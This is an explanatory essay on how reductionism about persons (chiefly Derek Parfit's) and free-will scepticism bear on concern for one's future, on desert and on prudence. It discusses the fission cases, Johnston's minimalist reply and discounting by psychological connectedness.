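# How Beliefs About Personal Identity and Free Will Change What People Value

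## What reductionism about persons and the denial of free will claim

In metaphysics, the question of personal identity is what makes someone one and the same person at different times, and the question of free will is what control people have over their own acts. Fear of death, saving for old age, guilt and the wish to see a criminal suffer all seem to depend on some answer to these questions, so someone who changes their answer may have to reconsider those feelings and plans.

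Suppose a woman has always believed that a lasting inner self lies behind her changing thoughts, and that this self was present at her seventh birthday party and will be present when she is eighty. After some reading, she stops believing in it. She has the same body, memories and plans, but she no longer thinks that anything else must continue for her to continue. She used to dread the illnesses of old age because they would happen to that same inner self, and now she isn't sure what she was dreading.

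Or suppose a man wants the burglar who robbed his house to suffer in prison, even if the suffering would protect nobody. The man assumes that the burglar, with exactly the history and brain he had that night, could have chosen to walk past. If the man comes to doubt this, he loses his reason for thinking that the burglar deserves to suffer. The burglary was still just as bad, and the man may still want the burglar locked up to protect the neighbours.

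The woman has become a reductionist about persons, and the man has become a free-will sceptic. The two views are logically separate, so someone could stop believing in an inner self and still hold that the burglar chose freely. Both views leave a person with an old attitude that seemed to be about something they no longer believe exists. An artificial agent faces a similar problem, called an ontological crisis, when its goals refer to things that its new model of the world lacks.

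### What reductionists deny

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave reductionism its best-known modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Reductionism holds that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological facts, such as the persistence of a brain and body and the memories and intentions that link one time to another. Reductionists deny that identity involves any further fact. This further fact is usually taken to be the existence of a soul, or Cartesian ego, a purely mental thing that has the person's experiences. Someone may reject souls and still hold that identity is a further fact, and Parfit counts this view as non-reductionist too. He wrote that accepting reductionism had made him care less about his own death and more about other people.

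A reductionist need not be a materialist. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit allowed that a reductionist may see thoughts as something other than changes in the brain, as long as they do not belong to a mental substance.

Reductionism about persons is easiest to understand through a comparison by David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who likened the soul to a republic or commonwealth. France exists, but its existence just involves people living together in certain ways on a territory. Parfit also gives the example of a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of the old members start a club with the same name and rules. If the rules do not settle whether they have revived the old club or founded a new one exactly like it, and the members have no view, the question has no answer, even if we know everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty.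 A reductionist has to accept that "Will that future person be me?" could also be empty in some imaginable case where only part of a body and part of a mental life carry over.

In *A Response*, a reply to the philosopher Grant Gillett, Parfit (1987) argued that most people do not think of themselves this way, even if they have never noticed it. He claimed they believe their own survival is a deep fact that must hold completely or not at all. His evidence was people's reactions to imaginary cases. He had no survey, so his claim about most people is less well supported than the definition.

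Parfit thought a lasting inner self was possible, and he conceded that good evidence of reincarnation might have supported the idea. But he objected that experience gives no sign of such a self. Locke and Kant had both argued that memories might pass from one soul to the next in a series without the person noticing.

### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

If there is no inner self, something else has to connect a woman of sixty to the girl at the birthday party. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, proposed memory. On his account, nobody can have committed a crime that he does not now remember committing. This cannot be right as it stands, because people forget things they did, as Parfit forgot putting on his shirt one morning.

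His repair uses a chain of connections between days. The woman may remember nothing of a particular Tuesday twenty years ago, but today she remembers part of yesterday, yesterday she remembered part of the day before, and so on back to that Tuesday without a gap. An intention also links the day she forms it to the day she carries it out, and a belief or desire links all the days she keeps it.

Connectedness is the number and strength of these direct links between a person at two times, so it comes in degrees. Parfit counts it as strong when the links over a day number at least half of those that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The woman of sixty has thousands of direct links to herself yesterday, a good many fewer to herself at forty, and perhaps a handful to the seven-year-old, one of them a memory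 of the party. She is still continuous with the child, provided that no day in between fell below the threshold.

Of the two relations, only continuity can be the criterion of identity, because identity is transitive. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness is not transitive, because a person loses a few connections every day and the losses add up. Parfit still thought connectedness was more important than continuity, both in theory and in practice. This makes his view relevant to ordinary lives, where connectedness weakens a great deal, and not only to science-fiction thought experiments.

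Relation R is Parfit's name for connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. The requirement about causes deals with cases like this one. A climber loses consciousness in an accident, and his companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from being told about it, so it is not a real memory. The requirement can be more or less strict. Parfit thought that any cause would do when deciding what matters in survival, just as artificial eyes that gave perfect vision would be as good as natural ones. On his account, identity is Relation R so long as it does not branch, which it would do if one person were continuous with two later people at once. The further claim that Relation R is what matters, rather than identity, needs its own argument.

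Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, objected that Locke's approach is circular, because people can remember only their own experiences and so memory presupposes the identity it should explain. Parfit answered with "quasi-memory", which requires only that somebody had the experience and that it caused the apparent memory in the right kind of way. He imagined surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Italy, then seems to remember lightning striking a bell-tower in Venice. Paul confirms that he saw this, so she is quasi-remembering his experience. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of one's own past, and a reductionist can describe a chain of memories without first saying whose it is. Some people who reject souls still disagree, because they hold that nobody can pick out particular experiences, or say how they are connected,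 without mentioning the person who has them.

### Persons who are nothing further, and no persons at all

Reductionism sounds close to the Buddhist teaching of no-self, and in 1984 Parfit claimed that the Buddha agreed with him. Several of the Buddhist texts he quoted go further than he did. In one, the monk Nagasena tells a king that "Nagasena" is only a name, "for no person is found here". In his later essay Parfit called this view eliminative reductionism. It holds that there are bodies, thoughts and experiences, but not really any persons. Denying that something exists is sometimes right. There were never any witches, for example, only persecuted women. But Parfit thought it was wrong to deny that persons exist, and he compared a person to a bronze statue. Melting the statue destroys it but not the lump of bronze, so the two are not the same thing, yet the statue does not exist separately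 from the bronze. Likewise, a person has a body and thoughts and is distinct from them, but does not exist apart from them.

Parfit's view and the Buddhist denial of persons may be closer than their wording suggests. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit allowed that the ordinary concept of a person might include an identity that must always be determinate, in which case a Buddhist could deny that anything fits the concept. He preferred to say that persons exist but don't have that kind of identity.

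Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*, defends a version of reductionism that is starker than Parfit's and comes from the philosopher Mark Siderits. On this view, nothing made of parts ultimately exists, so persons do not, but they are real by convention because the belief in them is useful. Someone who identifies with her future self looks after her health and saves for retirement, which reduces suffering. Hidalgo acknowledges that other scholars read the Buddhist sources differently, and that some of them think conventional things are real in their own way. If persons do not ultimately exist, rights and promises need an explanation that does not depend on anyone holding them, whereas on Parfit's view persons do exist.

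### Determinism, chance and desert

The burglar's case requires a different set of terms. Determinism is the thesis that every event, including every human action, is the inevitable result of earlier events and the laws of nature. Compatibilists hold that free will and responsibility can exist even if every act has sufficient prior causes. Incompatibilists think that determinism would rule out free will. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will. Libertarian free will is the power to make choices that earlier causes do not settle but that are still up to the agent. In *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, Moore gives the example of Maddy, who leaves a comfortable couch to get a beer though she almost chose not to.

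The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns that many contemporary writers use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility alone, and that an argument about responsibility need not apply to free will.

Free-will sceptics deny that anyone has the control that basic desert requires. Their general reason, as Caruso gives it in *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications*, is that what people do and the way they are ultimately result from factors beyond their control. Basic desert means deserving blame, praise or suffering just because of what one did, whatever good or harm follows from giving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a thought experiment in which an all-knowing judge hands out rewards and punishments after death, when they can no longer deter, reform or protect anybody.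 Only basic desert could then make it fitting for the judge to treat two people even slightly differently because of how they had lived.

The sceptic's case against free will need not depend on determinism. Hard determinists such as Spinoza and d'Holbach based their case on it, but few philosophers are hard determinists today, mainly because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics has put universal determinism in doubt. Ted Honderich replies that cause and effect still govern at the level of brains and choices. Most sceptics now hold a successor to hard determinism, such as hard incompatibilism, on which nobody has basic desert whether determinism is true or false.

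The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* uses an example to explain why chance would not help make someone responsible. Suppose an agent decides to steal, but right up to the moment of decision there was a chance that she would decide otherwise. Then there is a possible world exactly like the actual one until that moment, with the same upbringing, reasons and deliberation, in which she makes the other decision. Nothing about her beforehand accounts for the difference between the two worlds, so the difference is a matter of luck, and it is hard to see how luck could make her responsible for stealing. Indeterminism removes the sufficient cause of her decision but does not, by itself, give her any control over it.

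Libertarians have several answers, but each has difficulties. Some insist that something about the agent accounts for the difference. Alfred Mele has worked out a theory in which chance operates earlier, affecting which beliefs come to mind while someone deliberates, so that her final judgement can settle the decision in the ordinary way. But then events that were not up to her may determine decisions that the theory counts as free, which incompatibilists do not usually allow. Carl Ginet's account does not appeal to causes at all. It relies on the agent's sense that she is directly making the act happen, though Ginet grants that direct stimulation of the brain might produce an event with that same quality. Others hold that the agent herself, rather than any event in her, causes the decision. Hard incompatibilists concede that such a power could in theory supply the control that desert requires,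 but object that it does not fit the best physical theories.

A sceptic about free will can still ask the burglar why he did it, demand an apology, press him to reform and support locking him up if he is dangerous. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom keep the forward-looking parts of holding people responsible, which aim at reconciliation or the wrongdoer's moral formation, and reject some of the backward-looking parts.

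### Judgement, feeling and conduct

If the burglar's victim accepts the sceptic's argument, he may judge that his wish for the burglar to suffer is unjustified. He may also feel that wish less strongly, and he may act differently, for example by dropping his letter asking the court for a longer sentence. Each of these changes may occur without the others.

Reactive attitudes, P. F. Strawson's term for responses such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt, combine judgement with feeling. In an interview with Cogito, Parfit distinguished resentment from anger. Resentment includes the belief that the other person deserves to suffer, so someone who gives up that belief may still feel plain anger, like the anger that sometimes made Parfit want to kick his car. He thought that not endorsing one's anger would probably make it weaker and shorter, and that even if it did not, the change of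 judgement might affect how one acts.

The woman's beliefs, feelings and actions can also change separately. Part of her concern about old age is anticipation, which means looking forward to or dreading an experience as one's own. A mother may care more about her child's future pain than about her own, but she cannot anticipate the child's pain in this sense. The woman might conclude that anticipation rests on a false belief and go on anticipating anyway. She might also keep paying into her pension whatever she feels, because she has projects and is the person most likely to finish them.

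Each kind of change calls for different evidence. Whether an attitude is justified is a matter for argument, and some philosophers think metaphysics is irrelevant to that argument. On a view usually ascribed to Hume, people can care about anything, whatever the facts. Mark Johnston, one of Parfit's main critics, holds that metaphysics is always irrelevant to practical concerns. Parfit rejected both positions. The evidence about feelings is largely what people say about themselves. Parfit called his own case "simply a report of psychological effects" and added that others might react differently. To learn about conduct, researchers have to observe what people do, ideally after changing only one belief. Asking volunteers to choose a fair sentence for an imaginary burglar shows their judgement but not their conduct. A real change of feeling may also have nothing to do with metaphysics. For example,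 the victim may have stopped resenting the burglar because ten years have passed.

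## The argument that identity is not what matters in survival

By "what matters in survival", Parfit meant whatever gives people a reason for the special concern, including dread and hope, that they have about their own futures. Someone facing a year of pain has as much reason for this concern as someone facing a year of holidays. Parfit argued that the reason comes from Relation R and not from identity. Most people would say that they care about next year's toothache because it will be theirs, and he thought this was a mistake.

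In ordinary life, identity and Relation R occur together. The woman who wakes up tomorrow with today's memories and plans is also the same woman, so we cannot tell from an ordinary night's sleep which relation she should care about. In his interview with Cogito, Parfit compared his method to a laboratory experiment. Scientists separate two factors that normally occur together, find out which one has the effect, and conclude that it has the same effect outside the laboratory. He thought it would be unreasonable to agree that Relation R is what matters in an imaginary case but insist that identity is what matters in all ordinary cases.

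### One brain, two bodies

The case that drew Parfit into philosophy comes from the British philosopher David Wiggins. Wiggins discussed real epilepsy patients who seemed to have two separate streams of experience, each unaware of the other, after surgeons disconnected the hemispheres of their brains. He then imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a brain into a different empty skull. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, calls the patient Derek and the two people who wake up Lefty and Righty.

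Parfit first considers transplanting only half of a brain. People have survived strokes and injuries that cost them the use of half their brain, and some of them changed little psychologically. If Derek would also survive having his whole brain transplanted into another body, it would be unreasonable to deny that he would survive having one half transplanted after the other had been destroyed. So if only the left half goes into a new body, the resulting person, Lefty, is Derek. Parfit assumes that either half could support a full mental life on its own. This may not be true of most people, but he sees no harm in assuming it, because he is testing beliefs about what matters, not predicting what surgeons will be able to do.

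If both transplants succeed, Lefty and Righty cannot both be Derek, because they would then be the same person, and there are two of them. Derek cannot be just one of them either, because he has exactly the same relation to both, so nothing could make him Lefty rather than Righty. The remaining answer is that he is neither. According to Kowalczyk, Parfit thought that there was no fact of the matter and that "neither" was only the best description of the case.

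The last step compares Derek's relation to Lefty in the two operations. In both, Lefty has the left half of Derek's brain, a body just like his, and his memories and character. The only difference is what happens to the right half. When Lefty alone wakes up, Derek has survived, so his relation to Lefty contains everything that matters in survival. The relation is the same when Righty wakes up too, so it still contains everything that matters. But in that case Lefty is not Derek, so Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival.

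Parfit answers the objection that Derek is missing after the double transplant by imagining a community in which every couple has exactly two children, always twins, and a child who loses its sibling suffers psychological damage. The parents believe that every child needs a twin. Then some couples start having triplets. Strictly speaking, these children have no twins, but only because each has two siblings, and none will suffer the damage. The parents should conclude that every child needs at least one sibling. Likewise, Derek needs at least one future person who is psychologically continuous with him, and he loses nothing by having two.

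Parfit (1993) reports that Anthony Brueckner objected to a version of the argument that simply began with the premise that Relation R is what matters, saying that this premise needed support. The comparison between the two operations is meant to support it by starting from a case in which nearly everyone agrees that Derek survives. But the comparison relies on another premise, that Derek's reasons for concern about Lefty depend only on how the two of them are related, and not on whether somebody else wakes up down the corridor. Someone could deny this, since many things that people value do depend on what happens elsewhere.

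### Two people all along, or an animal left behind

The American philosopher David Lewis rejected the assumption that only one person went into the operating theatre. On his view, a person is a whole stretched out over time and made up of stages, each of which is the person during a short period. Lefty and Righty are two such wholes that share every stage before the operation and none afterwards, much as two roads may share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. The name "Derek" was ambiguous because it referred to both of them. Every earlier stage that has Relation R to Lefty after the operation is also a stage of Lefty, so identity and Relation R hold between the same stages, and the case gives nobody a reason to choose between the two relations.

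Lewis therefore has to say that two people lived Derek's life up to the operation, though nothing in that life gave any sign of it. To make this easier to accept, he proposed counting people as they are at a particular time. Before the operation Lefty and Righty share one body and one mind, so anyone counting the people in the waiting room should count one. He accepted that the answer is two if we count without reference to a particular time.

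Kowalczyk thinks this is still too implausible to accept. Suppose that, many years before the operation, Derek suffers badly with no compensating benefit. On Lewis's view, two people suffered if both halves of his brain later go into new bodies, but only one did if a half is lost on the way to the operating theatre. Such suffering seems bad, so the view implies that it was worse if both transplants succeed. Someone sitting beside Derek could not know how bad his suffering was until they heard about the surgery, even though the surgery could not affect what he went through.

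The other accounts of division run into similar trouble. Suppose that Derek ceases to exist if both transplants succeed, and that beforehand he made a sacrifice so that Lefty would benefit. If the surgeons send the right half to a clinic on Mars and then lose contact, nobody on Earth can tell whether Derek lived to enjoy the benefit of his sacrifice. Or suppose that Derek survives as both people, so that he is one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit did not find this absurd in 1971, but Suikkanen reports in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that he later thought it would distort the concept of a person beyond recognition. On this account, if Righty gives something up for Lefty, he is helping himself. But if Righty's half of the brain had been an exact copy that appeared by chance after the original was destroyed, he would be helping someone else. Even if the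 two had lived apart for decades, we would have to find out exactly what happened in the operation before we could judge the sacrifice.

Kowalczyk concludes that moral importance cannot depend on identity, whichever account of division is correct. He grants that some value depends on distant things. A painful visit to the dentist may be good because of its later effects, and the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable because of its history. But Derek's sacrifice need not affect what happens on Mars or have any historical connection to it. This argument needs fewer assumptions about persons than Parfit's. It is also about something slightly different, because someone could accept that the badness of suffering does not depend on identity and still think that Derek should dread only what will happen to Derek.

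Animalists, who hold that each of us is a human animal ("we are animals", in the words of *Another Argument for Animalism*), disagree with Parfit at an earlier point. A human animal does not go wherever part of its brain goes. Hummel (2018) explains in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that animalists deny that someone who receives another person's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, becomes that person. So they can deny that Lefty is Derek even when Lefty is the only one to wake up. The whole brain, however, also includes the brain stem, which keeps the body's basic functions going, and Peter van Inwagen's work suggests that a whole brain on its own might count as a human animal cut down to its essentials. An animalist could then agree that a person goes with the whole brain, but not with the cerebrum alone.

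This blocks the argument from division without showing that identity matters. After the single transplant, someone still has Derek's memories, affections and unfinished plans. If the animalist says that Derek has no more reason to look forward to that life than to a stranger's, many people will find that hard to accept. If Derek does have more reason, then something other than identity gives him that reason, and Parfit can reach his conclusion with only one transplant.

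Parfit used another imaginary operation against the simpler view that a person lasts exactly as long as their body. In it, he is partly paralysed, his identical twin is dying of a brain disease, and surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his brother's body. On the bodily view, Parfit would die, and his brother would wake up mistakenly believing he was Parfit. Parfit asked us to imagine being convinced instead that the person who wakes up would be him. We would then think of the new torso and limbs as a large transplant, no more troubling than a new heart or kidneys. So replacing the body below the neck does not matter in itself, and it could matter greatly only if it meant that the resulting person was not Parfit.

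Parfit admitted that most people, like him, would reject the bodily view and say that he survives the graft, so the example works best against those who accept that view. Suikkanen notes that Parfit briefly became an animalist in the 1990s before returning to a more sophisticated version of his old position. He could change his mind about what identity consists in without giving up the claim that identity is not what matters.

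### What a beating heart adds

Parfit had another argument, which does not depend on imagined surgery. Its first premise is reductionism, the view that personal identity just consists in other facts. Its second is that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can have rational or moral importance. It follows that personal identity cannot have such importance.

In the Cogito interview, Parfit explained the second premise with an example. He learns that his brother's plane has crashed, and asks whether his brother is still alive. He doesn't know whether his brother is unhurt or has been blown to pieces. Later he learns that his brother is in hospital with brain damage and will never regain consciousness, though a machine keeps his heart and other organs working. If Parfit asks again whether his brother is alive, he already knows what state his brother is in, and is asking only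 whether the word "alive" applies to it.

Suppose the word "alive" does apply to this man. Many people would infer that stopping his heart must be wrong, because it would be killing. Parfit thinks we should first ask whether it matters, in itself, that his heart is beating. If it doesn't, then it doesn't matter that he is alive either, because in his condition being alive consists in nothing more, and the doctors should stop his heart if he would have wanted them to. Parfit's slogan was that "what matters is reality, not how it is described", so the heartbeat can't matter just because it lets us use the word "alive".

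Not every question about a word is empty in this way. A patient who asks whether a treatment will hurt wants to know what it will feel like. But someone who always gets seasick crossing the Channel, and wonders whether seasickness counts as pain, already knows what the crossing will feel like. Parfit thought that once we know all the facts about physical and psychological continuity, asking "Will that person be me?" is like asking whether seasickness counts as pain.

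Parfit applies this to another operation, in which surgeons replace all his defective brain cells with healthy copies. They could do it in a hundred stages, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting copies of that part, or they could remove everything before inserting any copies. Someone who thinks that a person lasts as long as their brain has to say that Parfit survives the gradual method, as a ship survives the slow replacement of its planks, but dies if everything is removed first. The person who wakes up has exactly the same new cells either way, and the methods differ only in the order of the steps. Parfit concludes that if this difference in order does not matter in itself, neither does the death that consists in it.

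The argument also applies to free will. Parfit imagines a compatibilist who calls a choice free when nobody has yet discovered its causes. If a criminal's guilt doesn't depend on whether anyone has discovered the causes of the crime, then on this definition it doesn't depend on whether the criminal chose freely.

### Johnston's defence of ordinary concern

Mark Johnston accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that identity consists in other facts, but denied that anything follows about what people should care about. He called his position minimalism. People were concerned about their own futures, and about their friends and children, long before they had any theory of persons. Some of them may also have believed in souls, but they did not need that belief to justify their concern. Similarly, people kept using tables after learning that they are mostly empty space. P. F. Strawson made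 a similar claim about blame.

On this view, Parfit has shown that a certain picture of persons is false, but he wrongly assumed that ordinary concern depends on it. Many everyday boundaries, including those between one person and another, follow human concerns rather than divisions in nature. Johnston (1992) argued in *Reasons and reductionism* that if those concerns survive criticism, the boundaries are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets".

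Johnston therefore reverses Parfit's reasoning that continuing to exist can matter only if the body or the memories matter in themselves. He says that the body and memories can matter because they make up a person's continuing to exist. A painting, for example, can be valuable in its own right even though its paint and canvas are valuable only as parts of it.

Johnston also argued that Parfit's premise, that only the underlying facts can matter, has an absurd consequence. If everything is physical, then every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles, and no electron matters in itself. The premise would then imply that nothing matters, including a child's pain, the relief of suffering, and the psychological connections that Parfit wanted to put in the place of identity. Johnston concluded that the premise must be false.

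Parfit answered by narrowing the premise to claim only that a fact cannot matter if it is merely conceptual in relation to facts that do not matter. For example, someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then hears that there is a copse on it, learns only that "copse" is the word for such a group. Parfit thought that identity is related to physical and psychological continuity in this way. Facts about a person are not related to facts about particles in this way, because someone might know how every particle in a man's body moves, and understand every relevant concept, but still need chemistry, biology and psychology to work out everything about him. Under the narrower premise, a child's pain can therefore still matter even if the child is made of electrons.

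Much of this dispute is about what "consists in" means. Merricks (1999) explains in *Review of Dancy*, a review of essays on Parfit edited by Jonathan Dancy, that Johnston took it to mean supervenience, which requires only that any two situations that differ in who is identical with whom also differ in the underlying facts. If that is all it means, the argument is invalid, because what supervenes on the underlying facts could have value even if those facts were worthless in themselves, so Parfit needs a closer relation. Merricks also complains that Parfit said so little about his reductionism that readers could hardly tell what its practical consequences would be.

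In 2010 Johnston replied that identity cannot be merely conceptual, because nobody could discover that reductionism is true just by thinking about concepts. Parfit himself had said that evidence of reincarnation could have counted against reductionism. Hidalgo thinks this reply succeeds, but it may not, because Parfit's claim was about someone who already has no false beliefs about what persons are. Similarly, we have to look at a hill to find out whether there is anything on it besides trees, but once we know there isn't, the only question left is whether to call the trees a "copse". Parfit can say the same about identity once we know there are no souls.

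Johnston could grant this and still deny that conceptual facts are always unimportant. Hardly anyone cares for its own sake whether a ball crosses a painted line, but football supporters care a great deal whether it was a goal. Yet a supporter who saw the ball cross the line and knows the rules learns nothing more about the ball from hearing that it was a goal. Parfit could answer that supporters really care about winning the match and celebrating afterwards, but winning also depends on what the rules count as a win. So Parfit must hold that conceptual facts never matter in themselves, while Johnston must hold that some do and that identity is one of them. Johnston can deny that it matters whether the unconscious brother is alive, but then he needs to explain why identity is different.

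Hidalgo would defend Parfit's conclusion by giving up the idea that one fact ever consists in others. He favours the Buddhist view that wholes do not ultimately exist. One argument for this view is that a whole cannot be the same thing as its parts, because it is one and they are many. If it is something distinct, it still seems to get all its properties from them, so there is no need to suppose that it exists as well. Hidalgo argues that a convention such as identity matters only for its results, just as people have reason to prefer the germ theory of disease to the theory of humours because it prevents more suffering. He does not conclude that nothing matters, because he thinks the painfulness and pleasantness of experiences ultimately exist and matter in themselves. But he also has to deny that tables and laptops ultimately exist, and many people will be more confident that there are tables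 than that Johnston is wrong.

Hidalgo also objects that Johnston gave little positive support for minimalism. Even if Parfit's argument fails, some other attitude may still depend on a metaphysical belief. Parfit made a related point in the interview. He was inclined to think that nobody could deserve to suffer, whether determinism is true or false. Metaphysics would still matter to blame if he was right, because we would need to think about it to find out that no account of human choice could justify blame.

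By 2010 Johnston had come to deny that there are lasting selves and to think that people's dispositions help determine who they are identical with. He still maintained that identity matters in itself.

Other critics reject Parfit's practical conclusions for different reasons. Merricks reports that Robert Adams objected to the inference that identity is less important because it is "less deep", and that Simon Blackburn thought the practices Parfit attacked rest on what it is to be an agent who deliberates. Some Kantians argue that even people who accept Parfit's metaphysics have good practical reasons to set it aside when they decide what to do. Anomaly criticises this reply in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*. Hummel agrees with Parfit that people plan for their futures because of relations more important than identity, but thinks philosophers have exaggerated how far theories of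 identity and practical concerns constrain each other.

### Whether facts can make caring reasonable

Parfit and Johnston both assume that concern for one's future can be justified or unjustified. Hume is usually read as denying this. On this reading, people have reason to do whatever would get them what they want, and a want can be rational or irrational only if it depends on other wants. If this is right, learning whether there is an inner self could not make it reasonable or unreasonable to dread old age.

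Parfit's best-known reply describes a man with Future Tuesday Indifference, who cares about everything in his future except what will happen to him on Tuesdays. He chooses agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday or Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it. Parfit still thinks his preference is irrational, because he has a reason to avoid the much worse pain and the day it falls on gives him no reason to prefer it. A Humean has to call this preference very strange but not irrational.

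Parfit thought that the common attitude of caring more about the near future than the distant future had the same fault. It leads people to put off an ordeal even when they know that the delay will make it worse. But the distance won't make the ordeal any less painful when it comes, and it will still happen to them.

J. L. Mackie had argued that any values giving people reasons to act, whatever they want, would be too strange to exist. Parfit answered that a reason to avoid agony does not seem strange. He added that if there cannot be reasons for caring, there cannot be reasons for believing either, and we might as well give up philosophy and science. This second point is less convincing than the example of the Tuesdays. A Humean can reply that beliefs, unlike desires, are supposed to fit the facts, so evidence could give someone a reason to believe something even if nothing could give them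 a reason to want it.

Another Humean argument holds that moral beliefs necessarily move people to act, that mere beliefs cannot do this, and that moral beliefs must therefore be a kind of desire. Parfit denied that moral beliefs necessarily move anyone. He borrowed an example from Christine Korsgaard, in which a woman is so depressed that she cares about nothing. She may still believe that she has a reason to do something, because she will later regret not doing it, yet feel no inclination to do it.

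Even a Humean can accept part of what Parfit says about the woman who stopped believing in an inner self. If she dreaded the illnesses of old age only because she thought they would happen to that self, her dread depended on a false belief, so she has lost her reason for it. But if she dreaded them because they would hurt her, whatever she turned out to be, a Humean will find no mistake in her dread, and Johnston will say that her concern never needed the inner self. Parfit would still ask her why it matters that the person in pain will be her.

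## Concern for one's own future

A woman who no longer believes in an inner self still has to decide whether to keep paying into her pension. The money she gives up each month will benefit an eighty-year-old who will have some of her memories and perhaps few of her opinions. The usual defence of this sacrifice is the self-interest theory of rationality, which holds that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that their own life go as well as possible, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself.

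The theory requires equal concern for every part of one's future. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that his feelings a year later should be "just as important to me as my feelings next minute", provided he could forecast them equally well. So the woman may save a little less because she might die before she is eighty, but not merely because eighty is a long way off. Parfit agreed that distance in time is no reason to care less, but he argued that reductionists can have a different reason to care less about their old age.

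### What might happen to prudence

Some philosophers think that if reductionism is true, nobody has any reason to be especially concerned about their own future. Parfit called this the extreme claim. Sidgwick came close to it when he considered Hume's account of the self as a series of feelings and asked why one part of the series should care more about another part than about any other series. Richard Swinburne, who believes in souls, holds that bodily and psychological continuity have no value in themselves. If the extreme claim is right, the woman's only reason to prevent her pain at eighty is the reason she has to prevent anyone's pain.

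Parfit once replied that psychological continuity must matter, because without memories and intentions nobody could plan or even think, but he later admitted that this was a bad reply. Swinburne can agree that continuity is extremely useful to someone who has a soul, and still deny that it gives anyone a reason for concern when there is no soul. Parfit also compared the further fact, such as a soul, to the sun and continuity to a daytime moon, which may dominate the sky once the sun has set. Swinburne can answer that continuity may be the most important thing left without the further fact and still give no reason for concern.

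A more promising reply is that parents have reasons for special concern about their children that don't depend on being identical with them, so perhaps Relation R can give people a similar reason for concern about themselves. Parfit called this the moderate claim. But a defender of the extreme claim can ask why a parent should care now about what happens to the child in ten years, if no further fact makes the later child the same one. Parfit thought this objection had some force. He concluded that both claims were defensible, and he knew of no argument that refuted either.

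Reductionism might also change nothing. Someone could defend equal concern by pointing out that all the parts of a person's future are equally parts of that person's future. Parfit answered that this is true but trivial. In one sense all his relatives are equally his relatives, including distant cousins and, because of common descent, birds, but this would not entitle them to equal shares if he left most of his money to his children. Johnston's defence of ordinary concern avoids this reply, because he thinks such concern needs no metaphysical support. But most people already care less about their distant future, so defending their existing attitudes would not establish the equal concern that the self-interest theory requires.

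### Discounting by connectedness

Parfit's main argument against the self-interest theory relies on the moderate claim. If connectedness is one reason people have to care about their futures, and there will be much less of it in forty years than tomorrow, then it cannot be irrational to care less about what happens in forty years. In economics, a discount rate is the rate at which someone gives less weight to later benefits and harms. Parfit's discount rate depends on how much psychological connectedness weakens, not on time itself.

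Suppose that 90% of a boy's psychological connections survive each year, and that he cares about his future in proportion to the connections that remain. After two years 81% are left, after ten years about 35%, and after forty years about 1.5%. At fifteen he considers taking up smoking, which would give him 1 unit of pleasure now and an illness at fifty-five that does 20 units of harm. If he cares equally about his present and his future, he should refuse, because he would lose 19 units overall. But if he multiplies the harm by 1.5%, it counts for only about 0.3 units, which is less than the pleasure, so he starts smoking.

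The result depends heavily on the rate. If 93% of the connections survived each year, about 5.5% would remain after forty years, the illness would count for about 1.1, and the boy should refuse. Nobody can count connections precisely enough to tell these two rates apart. Parfit did not propose a constant rate. He thought that a person's connections to themselves next month were hardly weaker than their connections to themselves tomorrow, and that the large differences appeared over decades. He also thought that both continuity and connectedness mattered, and the boy will be fully continuous with the man of fifty-five. If continuity carried half the weight, the illness could never count for less than 10.

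Parfit claimed only that this kind of discounting is not irrational, not that anyone has to do it. He accepted that a discount rate could be too steep, but admitted it was hard to say when.

Parfit's first argument for the claim relied on the general principle that it is not irrational to think an important relation matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. Shelly Kagan objected that ordinary lives might be an exception, because perhaps only a drastic loss of connections, greater than any that people actually undergo, would justify less concern. Parfit agreed that he could not use the principle to rule out an exception to it. He relied instead on examples such as friendship, indebtedness and complicity, which people reasonably take to matter less when they are weaker, and insisted that nobody could defensibly treat connectedness differently. Sauchelli, in *Personal identity*, an introduction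 to Parfit's work on the subject, is not sure that this answers the objection. The examples do make lesser concern look reasonable, but a defender of equal concern can point to relations that work the other way, such as a mother's love for her son, which need not weaken because he has changed a great deal since he was five.

### Imprudence as a wrong done to someone

If the boy's decision is not irrational, we need some other way to criticise it. Parfit thought that great imprudence was always sad and often tragic, but he doubted that calling it "imprudent" would still be enough. People who see nothing wrong in unchastity no longer treat "unchaste" as a criticism, and "imprudent" could also stop being a criticism once nobody thinks that imprudence is foolish.

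Parfit proposed that we should condemn great imprudence as morally wrong. It would be wrong to expose another person to a painful early death for a small pleasure, and a boy who takes that risk with his own life hardly identifies with the man who will fall ill. Parfit compared such future selves to future generations, who do not exist yet, have no vote and cannot defend themselves. By a "self" he meant a stretch of a person's life whose parts are strongly connected, not a separate being inside the person.

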